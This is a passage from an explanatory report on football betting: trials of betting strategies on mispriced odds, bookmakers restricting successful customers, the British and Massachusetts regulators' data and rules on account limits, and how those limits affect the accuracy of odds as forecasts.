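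The final balance makes the home bets look worse than they were. When stakes are a percentage of the balance, a 0.5% gain followed by a 0.5% loss leaves slightly less than the starting sum, and this shortfall adds up over thousands of bets. Doubling the percentage doubles the effect of the average return but quadruples the shortfall, so the balances at two stake sizes are enough to separate the two effects. At 1% stakes, the €1,000 shrank to €98. Together with the €583, this implies that someone placing equal stakes would have finished about 17 stakes ahead after ten years, close to breaking even. They would have been about 270 stakes ahead at the end of 2019 and then lost almost all of that gain.

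Subtracting 0.04 instead of 0.05 gave better results. By the same calculation, the profit was then about 170 stakes over 33,750 home bets, or 0.5% per bet. The standard error is around 0.7 percentage points, so even this return can't be distinguished from zero.

Turchetto blames the pandemic. Home teams lost their crowds, away wins became more common, and bets on home teams lost money while bets on away teams made it. A sensible bettor, in this account, would have stopped backing home teams or switched to visitors, but that advice relies on hindsight. Hegarty and Whelan's study of matches without crowds, described earlier, found that bookmakers had reduced the home advantage in their odds by about the right amount, at least in four big leagues. If the average odds had adjusted correctly, empty stadiums alone shouldn't have produced two years of losses.

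Two other tests use the odds of Pinnacle, the sharp bookmaker, instead of the average odds of all bookmakers. Their strategy is to remove the margin from Pinnacle's odds, treat the resulting probability as the true one, and bet whenever another bookmaker offers higher odds than that probability implies.

*If you can't beat them, join them*, by the betting analyst Buchdahl, reports a 2015 trial on old odds and a record of bets posted on a website from August 2015. Each posted bet had to have a predicted return above 2%. The newsletter article *A view from the Pinnacle* applies much the same idea to 22 European leagues, using data that extend into the 2025/26 season.

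| Test against Pinnacle's odds | Bets | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchdahl, old odds | nearly 67,000 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Buchdahl, posted in advance | nearly 18,000 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| *A view from the Pinnacle*, odds before closing, from 2012/13 | 31,247 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| *A view from the Pinnacle*, closing odds, from 2019/20 | 23,418 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| *A view from the Pinnacle*, closing odds, from 2023/24 | 6,806 | 4.2% | 1.9% |

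The posted bets are the most persuasive evidence, because Buchdahl could not adjust the method after seeing the results. If their average odds were 3.50, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, and the return would be three standard errors above zero. But Buchdahl wrote the article for a company that sells alerts about changes in Pinnacle's odds, and so had a reason to present the method favourably.

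The drop to 1.9% in the last row may mean the opportunity is shrinking. According to the article, Pinnacle's closing odds may have become less accurate, or bettors exploiting differences between bookmakers may now be pushing them in the wrong direction. The drop could also be luck. At odds of 2.50, the gap between 1.9% and 4.2% would be about one and a half standard errors, and the author picked the starting season after seeing on a chart where profits had begun to lag.

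These tests support each other less than independent tests would. Turchetto and the newsletter both took their odds from football-data.co.uk, the website that Buchdahl runs, and the periods overlap. All the tests assume that the bookmaker would have accepted the bet. They do show that individual bookmakers still offered generous odds after the original study was published in 2017. Pinnacle's odds seem to identify such odds better than a plain average does, although the tests cover different leagues and years.

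### Stakes of $1.25

The study's introduction says bookmakers began to restrict the researchers' accounts a few weeks after the real betting started, but later passages say a few months. Some bookmakers held bets for "manual inspection" before accepting them. In most cases, they refused the bet or offered a stake below $50. The study reproduces four of these offers.

| Bookmaker | Largest stake allowed | Share of the intended $50 |
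|---|---|---|
| William Hill | ¥2,428, about $24 | 49% |
| Interwetten | $11.11 | 22% |
| Betway | $10.45 | 21% |
| Sportingbet | $1.25 | 2.5% |

At an expected return of 5%, a $50 bet earns $2.50 on average, and a $1.25 bet earns about six cents. For either bet, someone has to watch the odds, open the bookmaker's site and place the bet.

The researchers also stopped because bookmakers were presumably not limiting bets at random. If they cut stakes mainly on their most generous odds, the bets that remained at full size would be worse than those in the simulations, by an unknown amount. Separately, the bookmaker Doxxbet closed its website to customers while it held €90 of the group's money. As of August 2017, its support staff had not replied to the researchers' emails.

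Even before the limits, the profit was only about $190 a month for three researchers and a helper who placed most of the bets. The notes accompanying the code say that the group would still be betting if bookmakers had not blocked them, but also call the effort "completely worthless" given the time and the money.

### Is the market "rigged"?

Kaunitz and colleagues call the online betting market rigged in their study's subtitle because bookmakers advertise odds to everyone but keep the customers who lose and restrict those who win. They are not alleging fixed matches or manipulated odds. They stress that their own betting was legal and followed the bookmakers' rules.

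In Hamilton's article *The Boffins, The Bookies and the Banhammer*, a William Hill spokesperson responded that the company restricts betting "in a small number of cases". The reasons given include abusing bonuses and taking more than a fair share of special offers and enhanced prices, which the company intends "for the many rather than a few".

The reference to special offers fits the experiment fairly well. A rule that always picks the highest odds in the market picks promotions whenever their odds are high enough, and a bookmaker that pays for promotions as advertising gets nothing from a customer who takes only those. But this can't justify every limit. Odds can also be too high because the bookmaker was slow or mistaken, and then the customer has just found a good price. The study contains no sign that the group abused bonuses.

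Operators restrict only "a small number" of their customers overall, but the phrase is misleading about successful customers, who are restricted more often. In British data reported by InGame, operators had restricted 4.3% of accounts. Nearly 47% of the restricted accounts were in profit, compared with 25% of unrestricted accounts.

Winning was also probably not why the bookmakers restricted the researchers. Their total profit was less than $1,000 across several firms, and the result of a few dozen bets at any one firm would have been mostly luck. They may well have been losing at some of the bookmakers that limited them. A bookmaker could learn much more from the odds they chose than from their balance, and could do so within weeks.

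Kaunitz and colleagues compare the practice to "bait and switch" advertising, in which a shop advertises goods that it doesn't intend to sell as described. Such advertising is unlawful in Britain, Australia and the United States. The comparison is imperfect, because bookmakers accept bets at the advertised odds from most customers. It better fits advertisements that invite people to win without mentioning what happens to those who bet well. The researchers ask governments either to make bookmakers admit publicly that they ban successful customers or to forbid such bans. That admission would be enough to answer the charge of misleading advertising.

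### Other bettors with real money

Simulated profits are common, but few trials with real money have been documented. Buchdahl's record, for example, shows which odds were on offer, but not how many of the bets a bookmaker would have accepted from the same person. Buchdahl warns that soft bookmakers may restrict anyone who follows the method, and suggests disguising it with small stakes and combined bets, though small stakes also reduce the profits.

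In an American example, a bettor named Jude told the newsletter The Logbook about finding odds on American football that lagged behind the play, and multiplying a small sum twentyfold within a couple of months. Jude and a partner also exploited a half-second delay after goals in ice hockey. They put much of their effort into staying below the point at which bookmakers would limit them. The figures are Jude's own and concern other sports, and the pair eventually gave up for personal reasons rather than because every account was closed. But as in the football experiment, they profited from odds that a bookmaker had failed to update, and had to keep the bookmaker from noticing.

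## Who gets limited, and by how much

Regulators in Britain and Massachusetts have asked bookmakers how many customers they restrict. Neither regulator reported football separately, so the answers cover all sports.

The British figures come from *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025), published in July 2025 by the Gambling Commission's chief executive. Some of the largest online bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of their 14,923,840 accounts active in 2024, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons. This excludes measures against money laundering and checks on customers' finances.

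In Massachusetts, bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts in December 2024, according to a memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025). This figure isn't directly comparable with the British total, so it doesn't show that American bookmakers are more tolerant. The British total includes closed accounts, while the Massachusetts figure covers only reduced stakes, for which the British rate was 2.68%. The Massachusetts figure is also a share of everyone who had registered since legal betting began there, many of whom had probably stopped betting.

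### Four kinds of restriction

The most common restriction is a reduced stake factor, the share of the normal maximum stake that a bookmaker lets a particular customer bet. If the normal maximum is £2,000 on a Premier League match and £100 on a minor-league one, a customer with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet £100 on the first and £5 on the second. Bookmakers can also raise the factor above 1 for customers whose bets they want.

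A bookmaker can instead close the account, or leave it open but stop accepting bets from it, for example by setting the stake factor to zero. The mildest option is to ban a customer from certain markets, such as horse racing, and accept their other bets as usual.

| Restriction in Britain | Share of active accounts | Share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced stake factor | 2.68% | 62.17% |
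| Account closed | 2.23% | 51.69% |
| Betting facilities withdrawn | 0.83% | 19.15% |
| Ban from certain markets | 0.25% | 5.72% |

The last column adds up to 139% because some accounts had more than one restriction. Rhodes infers that bookmakers often reduce a customer's stakes before closing the account. But several bookmakers reported that they never close accounts for commercial reasons, and some rely almost entirely on stake factors.

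A reduced stake factor can range from a trivial cut to an effective ban. The two regulators used different bands, so the table shows both sets side by side.

| Stake allowed in Britain, as share of normal maximum | Share of stake-factored accounts | Stake allowed in Massachusetts, as share of normal maximum | Share of limited accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to under 100% | 6.0% | 75–99% | 3.4% |
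| 50–89% | 7.5% | 50–74% | 14.3% |
| 10–49% | 29.4% | 25–49% | 11.9% |
| 1–9% | 36.2% | 1–24% | 57.6% |
| Under 1% | 22.4% | Under 1% | 12.7% |

In Britain, 58.6% of stake-factored accounts were limited to less than a tenth of the normal maximum stake. In both places, more than four-fifths were limited to less than half. The percentages for the British bands add up to 101.6%, so at least one is slightly wrong, but not by enough to matter here.

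The effect of a limit also depends on how much the customer wants to bet. Someone who stakes £10 at a time would not be affected if their maximum stake were cut from £2,000 to £1,000, but would be if it were cut to £2.

### What triggers a limit

Five large American bookmakers discussed their methods at a public hearing in September 2024. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.11.24 OPEN* (2024), BetMGM's traders decide whom to limit, looking at betting patterns as well as results. BetMGM gave the example of a customer who usually bets $25 and suddenly tries to stake $5,000, according to CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*. Bookmakers also watch for syndicates, whose members all back the same outcome at once, and for software that places rapid bets through real customers' accounts.

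Courtsiding and arbitrage also trigger limits. A courtsider bets from the stadium a second or two before the bookmaker adjusts its odds to what has just happened. An arbitrage bettor backs every outcome at different bookmakers when the best odds guarantee a profit. If two bookmakers offer 2.10 on opposite sides of a half-goal handicap, €50 on each side returns €105 whatever the result.

The operators denied that they limit people for winning. Kenneth Fuchs of Caesars said "we are not banning customers for beating us", and that a big win after a run of losses would cause no concern. But Cory Fox of FanDuel said the company's reviews consider the outcomes of a customer's bets, along with the type of bet and market, and that it wants to avoid "unsustainable losses".

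Most of the behaviour on the operators' list is a way of getting odds that are too high. Customers who do this will win on average, even if they haven't won yet. The operators' denial could therefore be true even if they limit people for being likely to win, as bookmakers probably did with Kaunitz and colleagues.

Judging customers by patterns also produces mistakes. Jeremy Kolman of BetMGM said the company had no specific definition of an "advantage player" and that a self-described casual bettor could be classed as one. Fanatics admitted restricting some accounts by mistake. BetMGM said it had resolved the cases of casual bettors caught up in its analysis, but did not indicate how many customers never complained.

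### Limits and the closing odds in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts regulator tested whether limits were linked to closing line value, which measures how much better a customer's odds were than the closing odds. It hired an analyst to compare the two using data from the bookmakers. Customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have a reduced stake factor, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, who get personal hosts and other benefits from bookmakers.

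The memo concludes that bookmakers cut the limits of players who tend to win and raise those of players who tend to lose. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the regulator didn't collect profits or losses. The memo also doesn't report how strong the link is.

The study has a larger gap because the regulator asked for the closing line value of customers with a stake factor below or above 1, but only for the number of customers whose factor was exactly 1. The data therefore can't show how many people beat the closing odds and kept their normal limits. Nearly all limited customers could be good at finding high odds even if bookmakers haven't noticed most of the people who are good at it.

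The regulator requested a second set of figures for the same accounts for June 2025, about six months after the first set. Most stake factors had not changed, even where closing line value had changed substantially.

Bookmakers may rarely reconsider a limit, or they may have had too little new evidence to justify a change. Someone who can bet only a few dollars has little reason to continue, and an average over a few bets is unreliable. If closing line value varies between bets with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, as in the earlier example, the average over ten bets has a standard error of 2.5 points. The staff suggested collecting the number of bets and the amounts staked, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a casual bettor will find it hard to show by betting that a bookmaker has misjudged them.

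### Profits and losses on restricted British accounts

The British data include profits and losses over the whole life of each account. Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts, and 51.29% had lost money, compared with 72.54% of all active accounts.

These percentages imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss, so an account in profit was about 2.6 times as likely to be restricted.

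Most of those accounts probably belonged to people who had been lucky. About a quarter of the unskilled bettors described at the start of the section on skill and luck would still be ahead after 230 bets each, so luck alone could produce a figure close to the 25.42%. A bookmaker has no reason to restrict someone who is likely to lose their winnings.

Restrictions also affect the comparison, because a limited or closed account adds little or nothing to its record. If a bookmaker chose some of those unskilled bettors at random and closed their accounts after 100 bets, about a third of the closed accounts would stay in profit permanently. The closed accounts would look more successful than those of equally unskilled customers who kept betting. This may explain some of the difference between 46.78% and 25.42%.

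A customer's loss also doesn't show that the bookmaker was wrong to limit the account. A bettor with an expected return of 5% at odds of 2.30 has more than a one-in-three chance of being behind after 50 bets. If the bookmaker limits the account at that point, the bettor appears in the statistics as a restricted customer who lost. An arbitrage bettor can have several losing accounts without ever having a losing day overall, because each bet that wins at one bookmaker is matched by a loss at another.

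The figures are consistent with bookmakers' claim that they don't simply remove winners, but the figures can't show how many of the 643,779 accounts belonged to skilled bettors.

### Why a survey found far more restrictions

The Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* contrasts the official 4.31% with the newspaper's own survey from January 2025, in which 31.8% of respondents had faced restrictions on at least one account in the past year and 43.6% had at some time.

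The gap arises partly because the Gambling Commission counted accounts, while the survey counted people. If every account had a 4.31% chance of being restricted, independently of the others, someone with three accounts would have a 12% chance of at least one restriction, and someone with eight would have a 30% chance, close to the survey's figure.

Restrictions by different bookmakers tend to fall on the same people, because someone who always looks for the highest odds is likely to worry several bookmakers. The restricted accounts must therefore belong to fewer people than this calculation suggests. The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered the survey, which a larger sample would not fix. Readers of a racing newspaper take betting more seriously than the average customer, and those with a grievance have more reason to complete a survey about it.

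Both figures may therefore be about right for the groups they describe. A typical online account is unlikely to be restricted within a year, but a keen bettor with several accounts faces a substantial risk. The risk is probably higher still for anyone following the betting rule that Kaunitz and colleagues used.

### The duty to explain limits in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has taken a step towards the openness that Kaunitz and colleagues called for.

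The Massachusetts regulator began looking into limits after customers complained that bookmakers had restricted them without notice. Only one operator came to the first public discussion, in May 2024. In a letter quoted in Vixio's *Operators No-Show At Massachusetts Roundtable On Wagering Limits*, FanDuel explained its absence by calling risk management "a core part of our business" and stressing the need to keep its system confidential.

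In December 2025, staff at the Massachusetts Gaming Commission proposed two alternative rules, InGame reported. One required bookmakers only to tell customers they had been limited, while the other also required them to give a reason. The second became the rule. Its text, in the commission's *205 CMR 238.30 Redline*, requires timely notice, "a specific explanation" and a list of the markets affected. It does not require bookmakers to lift any limit or hear an appeal.

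The commissioners filled in the details when they approved the rule in February 2026 (Edelstein, 2026, *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*). Bookmakers have 48 hours to notify the customer. If they cut a limit from $75 to $50 and later to $25, they have to explain each cut. They also had to explain limits already in place, some of them years old. One operator had suggested giving "due to a business decision" as the reason, which a commissioner called "kind of offensive".

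The rule took effect on June 1, 2026, and customers began posting their notices online the same day. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen signs of "targeting perceived market inefficiency", and another that it suspected an attempt to exploit delays in updating live odds. Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, concluded that both notices came from a template because they contained the same typing error, a repeated "indicative of". Edelstein, who had criticised limits at the 2024 hearing, thought Fanatics came closer to the rule's purpose by naming arbitrage.

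Most of the Fanatics notices in Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* refer to behaviour in line with "a network of restricted users". Customers learn what the bookmaker suspects, but not which bets or connections raised the suspicion.

At the 2024 hearing, Jake List of DraftKings warned that more detailed explanations would help customers evade the controls. If a notice said that a customer had taken outdated odds on 14 of their last 20 bets, a careless arbitrage bettor would know what to disguise. But a casual bettor whom the bookmaker had misjudged would need the same information to show the mistake, and current notices provide little of it.

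The Massachusetts regulator has started to check compliance. *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026) describes a staff memo alleging that Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers whom it limited between July 29 and September 7, 2026. The commissioners discussed the case on November 5, and the meeting papers included no penalty. If the allegation is correct, Fanatics limited an average of at least three customers a day during that period, in a state of about seven million people.

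### Whether bookmakers should have to accept bets

Britain has refused to impose a duty to accept bets, so bookmakers may turn customers away for being good at betting. Rhodes points out that gambling has no "universal service obligation" and that bookmakers may reject customers as long as they don't discriminate on a legally protected ground such as race or sex.

Rhodes wants bookmakers to tell customers how, when and why they might restrict an account, preferably before the customer deposits any money. The law firm Wiggin expects strong resistance to any duty to give reasons. Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* argues that customers have no right to bet, so a bookmaker that has warned them about possible restrictions can fairly keep its reasons private. This is a reasonable argument about contracts, but it is weaker if the warning is buried in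 terms and conditions while the bookmaker advertises the chance to win.

In Australian horse racing, minimum-bet rules require bookmakers to accept bets that would win up to a set amount. Basing the requirement on winnings limits the bookmaker's risk at long odds. If the amount were $1,000, a customer could insist on staking $1,000 at odds of 2.00, but only $111 at odds of 10.00.

According to the minutes of the Massachusetts hearing, which contain no figures, Fox said that bookmakers' revenue "plummeted" in Australia and Spain when they tried such rules. Bookmakers' revenue is what customers lose, so lower revenue would not by itself make customers worse off. Ordinary customers would be worse off if bookmakers responded by offering worse odds or fewer markets.

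Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts regulator, expects them to do that. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that he drew a comparison with Illinois, where some bookmakers responded to a tax on each bet by adding surcharges and others by setting minimum stakes. Gouker concedes that the comparison isn't exact. A tax on every bet raises the cost of serving every customer, whereas the cost of a minimum-bet rule depends on how much skilled bettors would stake.

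The operators' main argument depends on that amount. They say that limiting a few people lets them offer better odds and higher stakes to everyone else. Suppose ordinary customers stake 100 units and lose 5% of them, so the bookmaker makes 5 units. If skilled bettors with an expected return of 5% stake another 10 units, the bookmaker loses half a unit to them. To make the same profit, it would have to take 5.5% of ordinary customers' stakes, or 7.5% if skilled bettors staked 50 units.

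Operators told the hearing that limits affect at most 1% of bettors, and Fox said that only 0.043% of FanDuel's bets are at the maximum the customer is allowed. These small percentages don't show whether limits turn away a little money or a lot, because people who give up after being limited place no bets, and those who continue might stake far more if they could. Neither regulator has published the sums involved.

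Bettors' representatives object more to the difference in how bookmakers treat winners and losers than to limits alone. At the hearing, the consultant Brianne Doura-Schawohl said that bookmakers punish people for winning while rewarding those who lose heavily. Raised limits and VIP status are linked to failure to beat the closing odds, which gives this complaint some support. Earlier, a commissioner had asked about a similar perception, that bookmakers entice customers to bet until they run out of money or are banned. FanDuel, Fanatics and BetMGM rejected it and pointed to their programmes for protecting customers from harm. Those programmes may help people who are losing too much, but they don't address the complaint about unequal treatment.

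Both regulators also worry that limits drive people to illegal bookmakers, but the evidence is thin. The journalist David Hill told the Massachusetts hearing that offshore bookmakers in Costa Rica had seen customers return after legal firms limited them, though those bookmakers have an interest in saying so. In Britain, an article on Gambling.com, *Gambling Commission* (2026), reports that the regulator's research found other important motives, including distrust of checks on personal data and a wish to find sites outside GamStop, the national self-exclusion scheme. General research on illegal gambling could easily miss skilled bettors because they are such a small group.

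Rhodes is also concerned about "multi-accounting", in which customers use several accounts to get around restrictions. The practice makes it harder for bookmakers to detect crime or suspicious betting on a match, so limits can weaken controls that protect the sport.

Some bookmakers don't set individual limits. Joe Brennan Jr. told the hearing that Prime Sports, which operates in New Jersey and Ohio, accepts the same maximum stake from everyone and may change its odds after a skilled customer bets. It offers fewer combined bets than its large competitors and attracts customers who don't want them. Brennan argued that the large firms offer more markets than they can monitor, and Fox also told the hearing that FanDuel might have 37,000 different bets available at once. A bookmaker with that many prices can't check them all closely, so it can either offer fewer or limit the customers who find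 the bad ones.

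## What account limits do to the odds as forecasts

A bookmaker that turns skilled customers away saves the money they would have won, but it also loses the information in their bets. Its odds then become worse forecasts unless it can get the same information elsewhere.

### How an informed bet corrects a price

Whelan (2026), in *Information and Market Structure*, describes how sharp bookmakers learn from their customers. They publish opening odds from their own models and accept only fairly small bets at first, because they are least certain of the odds then. They record how each customer has done and quickly change the odds if customers with good records back one side. They accept larger bets as the odds settle.

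In a made-up example, a bookmaker offers 1.95 on each side of a half-goal handicap. It thinks the home team's chance of covering the handicap is either 45% or 55%, with equal probability, so its estimate is 50%. A customer who picks the side with the better chance 80% of the time then backs the home team. The bookmaker can now be 80% sure that the home team's chance is 55%, so its estimate rises to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45%, or 53%. With the same margin, the new odds are 1.84 on the home team and 2.07 on its opponent.

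Casual customers' bets contain much less information. If they pick the right side 52% of the time, one bet on the home team raises the estimate only to 50.2%. Matching the one informed bet would take about 17 more casual bets on the home team than on its opponent. Even those bets would give no information about the result if the customers were simply fans of the home team.

The informed customer has an expected return of 0.53 × 1.95 − 1, or 3.4%, so a €100 bet costs the bookmaker about €3 on average. If the bookmaker then cuts its odds from 1.95 to 1.84 and other customers stake €2,000 on the home team, the cut saves it about €117 on average. This is why the sharp bookmaker Pinnacle can afford to welcome winners. *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, by Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, quotes Pinnacle's website on its need for "sharp players to help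 tighten our odds".

Informed customers may try to mislead the bookmaker. Chicago Booth's *How Bookies Can Outwit Smart Bettors* describes a theoretical model by Birge, Feng, Keskin and Schultz in which a bettor places a few small bets on the wrong side, waits for the price to move, and then bets heavily on the right one. The bookmaker's best defence is to move the price slowly enough that the bluff costs more than it gains. So even a bookmaker that accepts every informed bet may have reason not to adjust its odds fully after each one.

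Informed betting can't make the odds perfect either. Research costs money, and nobody would pay for it if the odds already reflected all available information. But without research, the odds would stop reflecting that information. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz described this paradox in 1980, and Whelan applies it to betting, arguing that some errors have to remain for informed bettors to cover their costs.

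A bookmaker that refuses an informed bet can still learn from the attempt and change its odds. But a customer who can stake only €1 will probably soon stop trying to bet, and the bookmaker then has to rely on its less informed customers or on other firms' prices.

### Sharp and soft bookmakers

Grant and colleagues compared the sharp bookmaker SBOBet with the soft bookmaker Ladbrokes at nine points in the 24 hours before each of 2,132 matches in six European top divisions. SBOBet had changed its odds since the previous check 77% of the time, and Ladbrokes 12.4%.

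Frequent changes make odds more accurate only if the bookmaker responds to the right bets. Grant and colleagues describe sharp bookmakers as trying to balance the stakes so that they make the same profit whatever the result, whereas Whelan describes them as trying to learn the true probabilities. These aims conflict when fans bet heavily on a popular club. Balancing the stakes means shortening the club's odds, which makes the forecast worse, so a bookmaker that wants accurate odds ignores those bets. The good calibration of Asian handicap odds suggests that sharp bookmakers don't simply move their odds in line with the amounts staked.

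Soft bookmakers can copy sharp bookmakers' odds or, as Hegarty and Whelan report, buy forecasts from them, instead of spending heavily on working out probabilities themselves. Soft bookmakers' customers put little pressure on them to offer better odds, since the typical bettor has only two active accounts, according to Whelan.

### Errors that survive

Account limits let a soft bookmaker leave a bad price in place. If Pinnacle offers odds that are far too high, informed customers will bet large sums until it lowers them. A soft bookmaker that makes the same mistake may lose only a few small bets. It may also offer high odds on purpose, as advertising, because it can restrict customers who bet only at those odds.

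Grant and colleagues looked for combinations of bets at soft and sharp bookmakers that would guarantee a profit. They collected the odds within 30 seconds of each other so that both prices were available at once. They found such combinations in 545 of the 2,132 matches (26%), and about half involved backing the favourite at a soft bookmaker. They conclude that account limits generally prevent bettors from exploiting these combinations, which helps explain why the combinations were so common.

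A guaranteed profit shows that two prices conflict, but not which one is wrong. In a 2013 study summarised by Grant and colleagues, Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch found that guaranteed profits were possible in only 0.8% of 12,782 matches using soft bookmakers alone, but in 19.2% when bets could also be combined with Betfair. The bets at the bookmakers made an average profit of about 7%, while those on Betfair roughly broke even, so the bookmakers' odds were usually the ones that were wrong.

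Grant and colleagues point out that the bookmakers' odds in that study had no time stamps, so some of the opportunities may never have existed. The study also included Betfair prices from up to two days before the match, when customers can bet very little there. Because the study selected the largest disagreements, the 7% is not evidence about a typical soft bookmaker's price.

### Shading the odds against a popular team

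A bookmaker can also misprice a match to exploit its customers' preferences, which is called shading. If most customers will back a popular team at slightly worse odds, the bookmaker can shorten the team's odds and still take most of its bets on that team. The odds then overstate the team's chance, and the formulas for removing the margin can't correct the error.

Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, argues that bookmakers do this in American football. They set a point spread, which is a handicap that gives both teams roughly equal chances, and customers usually risk 110 units to win 100. Let p be the favourite's chance of beating the spread and f the share of bets on the favourite. For each unit that customers try to win, the bookmaker has

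expected profit = 2.1 × (f + p − 2pf) − 1

where the expression in brackets is the share of bets that lose on average. If p is 50%, the profit is 5% however customers bet. If 63% of them back a favourite whose true chance is 48%, it rises to 6.1%.

Informed bettors limit how far the bookmaker can distort the odds. At these odds a bettor needs to win 52.4% of the time to break even, so if the favourite's chance falls below 47.6%, anyone who knows this can profit by backing the underdog. Levitt argues that these bettors could bring in enough money to stop large distortions from lasting.

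An earlier version, *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002), tested the theory on 19,770 picks by 285 people in an online contest, who chose the favourite 60.6% of the time. If ordinary customers bet the same way, the distorted spreads raised bookmakers' gross profit by about 23%. Over 21 seasons, favourites playing away beat the spread in only 46.7% of games, so backing all their opponents would have won just often enough to make a small profit. Informed bettors didn't remove this error, though they may have kept it small.

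Levitt's argument depends on the bookmaker having to offer everyone the same terms. Account limits weaken that assumption, because the bookmaker can keep the fans and exclude the people who would bet against them. Suppose 60% of customers back the popular team when the odds are fair, and each percentage point of shading reduces that share by one point. The most profitable amount of shading is then five points, about twice the 2.4 points that informed bettors would allow. But increasing the shading from 2.4 to five points raises the profit only from about 5.8% to 6.05%, so the bookmaker gains little by making its forecast so much worse.

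Shading can also go the other way in football. Grant and colleagues cite two studies, by Forrest and Simmons and by Franck and colleagues, which found that soft bookmakers offered better odds on popular teams, probably to attract customers. The odds would then understate those teams' chances, so a forecaster can't assume that the probability implied by a popular team's odds is too high.

### Bookmaker profit as the public's prediction error

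Dmochowski relates the bookmaker's profit to how much of the public's money is on the losing side. If Q is that share on average, and w is the profit on a winning bet of one unit, then for a bet with two outcomes and equal odds on both,

expected profit per unit staked = (1 + w) × Q − w

At the usual American odds, a winning bet pays a profit of 0.909 per unit staked (w). The bookmaker keeps 4.5% of all the money staked if half of it is on the losing side (Q = 0.50), and 8.4% if 52% of it is (Q = 0.52). Excluding people who tend to pick winners raises Q, so it can increase the bookmaker's profit per unit staked even if the odds stay the same.

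A strong public preference for one team doesn't by itself raise Q. If 75% of the money is always on teams with an even chance, those teams lose half the time and Q averages 50%. The bookmaker earns more only if it also shades the odds against those teams, or if the public's choices are worse than random for some other reason. Levitt's formula leaves out the second possibility because the share of bets on a team is assumed to be unrelated to the result.

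Dmochowski tested these ideas on 1,139 baseball games at DraftKings between May and August 2026. The share of money bet on favourites was 25 to 30 percentage points higher than the probability of winning implied by their odds. At that imbalance, each point of shading would have added 1.35 points to the bookmaker's profit. But Dmochowski detected no shading, and the estimated profit was 5.2% of stakes, close to the 4.4% that balanced betting would have produced.

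This doesn't contradict Levitt, because the 95% confidence interval for the profit runs from 0.9% to 9.4%, which allows for up to 3.7 points of shading, and Levitt's theory requires only about two. The test would also miss most errors unrelated to the public's preferences. In simulations, it detected five-point errors 88% of the time when they were all against the side the public preferred, but only 6% of the time when they were unrelated to that preference.

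DraftKings restricts some customers, so its odds are relevant to the argument about limits, though the evidence comes from another sport. Dmochowski found that when the public's share of bets changed, the odds did not respond over the next 12 hours. DraftKings may have been following other bookmakers or responding to a few informed customers whose bets hardly affected the public percentages. Dmochowski notes that the theory doesn't yet cover bets with three outcomes, such as home win, draw and away win.

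### Why copied odds can be accurate

An informed bettor whom Ladbrokes restricts can bet at Pinnacle or on Betfair instead. The bet moves the price there, and soft bookmakers can copy the new price, so they benefit from the bettor's research without accepting the bet. Whelan therefore says that sharp bookmakers create information and soft ones distribute it.

Copying is often slow or incomplete. Among the soft bookmakers in Grant and colleagues' data, Bet365 had the closing odds most closely correlated with the sharp ones, while Ladbrokes and Stan James lagged behind. But averaging across bookmakers removes most of the error when only one firm is wrong. If 29 bookmakers offer 2.10 on a team and one offers 2.40, the average is 2.11. The raw implied probability falls only from 47.6% to 47.4%, although a bet at 2.40 may be very profitable. The average can therefore be accurate even when there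 are isolated high odds of the kind Kaunitz and colleagues looked for.

Averaging across bookmakers can't remove errors they share. Suppose each bookmaker's probability has its own random error of two percentage points, plus a one-point error copied from the market leader. The typical error is then 2.2 points for one bookmaker and 1.1 points for the average of thirty, and adding more bookmakers will never reduce it below one point. If every bookmaker restricted informed bettors, there would be no well-informed price to copy.

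### Accuracy at different bookmakers

The results from Goto and colleagues don't show that Pinnacle, which accepts informed bets, forecasts better than its soft competitors. It should, if accepting such bets gave a bookmaker a large advantage. Bet365's log loss was 0.0009 lower than Pinnacle's with the best simple formula for each bookmaker, but 0.0007 higher with an exponent fitted to past results. The ranking evidently depends on the method or on which matches each score covers.

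These differences are small, but log loss is not very sensitive to the errors that bettors exploit. If a bookmaker misprices an even chance by six percentage points in one match out of twenty, its average log loss rises by only about 0.0004. Bet365 could therefore have many more outdated prices than Pinnacle and still get a similar score.

Goto and colleagues also tested whether bookmakers with higher margins were less accurate. For each bookmaker and season, they compared the average booksum with the average log loss. The correlation was between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the conversion method, and all p-values were above 0.4.

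This test could easily miss a real effect. The p-values imply about 60 combinations of bookmaker and season, so a correlation of 0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Some seasons also have more surprising results than others. With about 7,000 matches in a season, luck alone typically moves the average log loss by around 0.005, several times the difference between bookmakers. Comparing bookmakers' scores on the same matches would remove most of this variation.

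The booksum is also a poor measure of how many informed customers a bookmaker accepts. Whelan (2024) argues that differences in Shin's estimate of insider betting, which closely follows the overround, are more likely to reflect costs and competition than differences in actual insider betting. A bookmaker in a country with high betting taxes might need a high margin even if it never restricted a customer.

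Comparisons with betting exchanges give more support to the argument that limits harm forecasts. In 2010, Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch compared eight bookmakers with Betfair on 5,478 matches from the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and found that Betfair's prices gave more accurate forecasts. Bets on outcomes for which a bookmaker offered better odds than Betfair earned above-average returns, and in some cases a profit.

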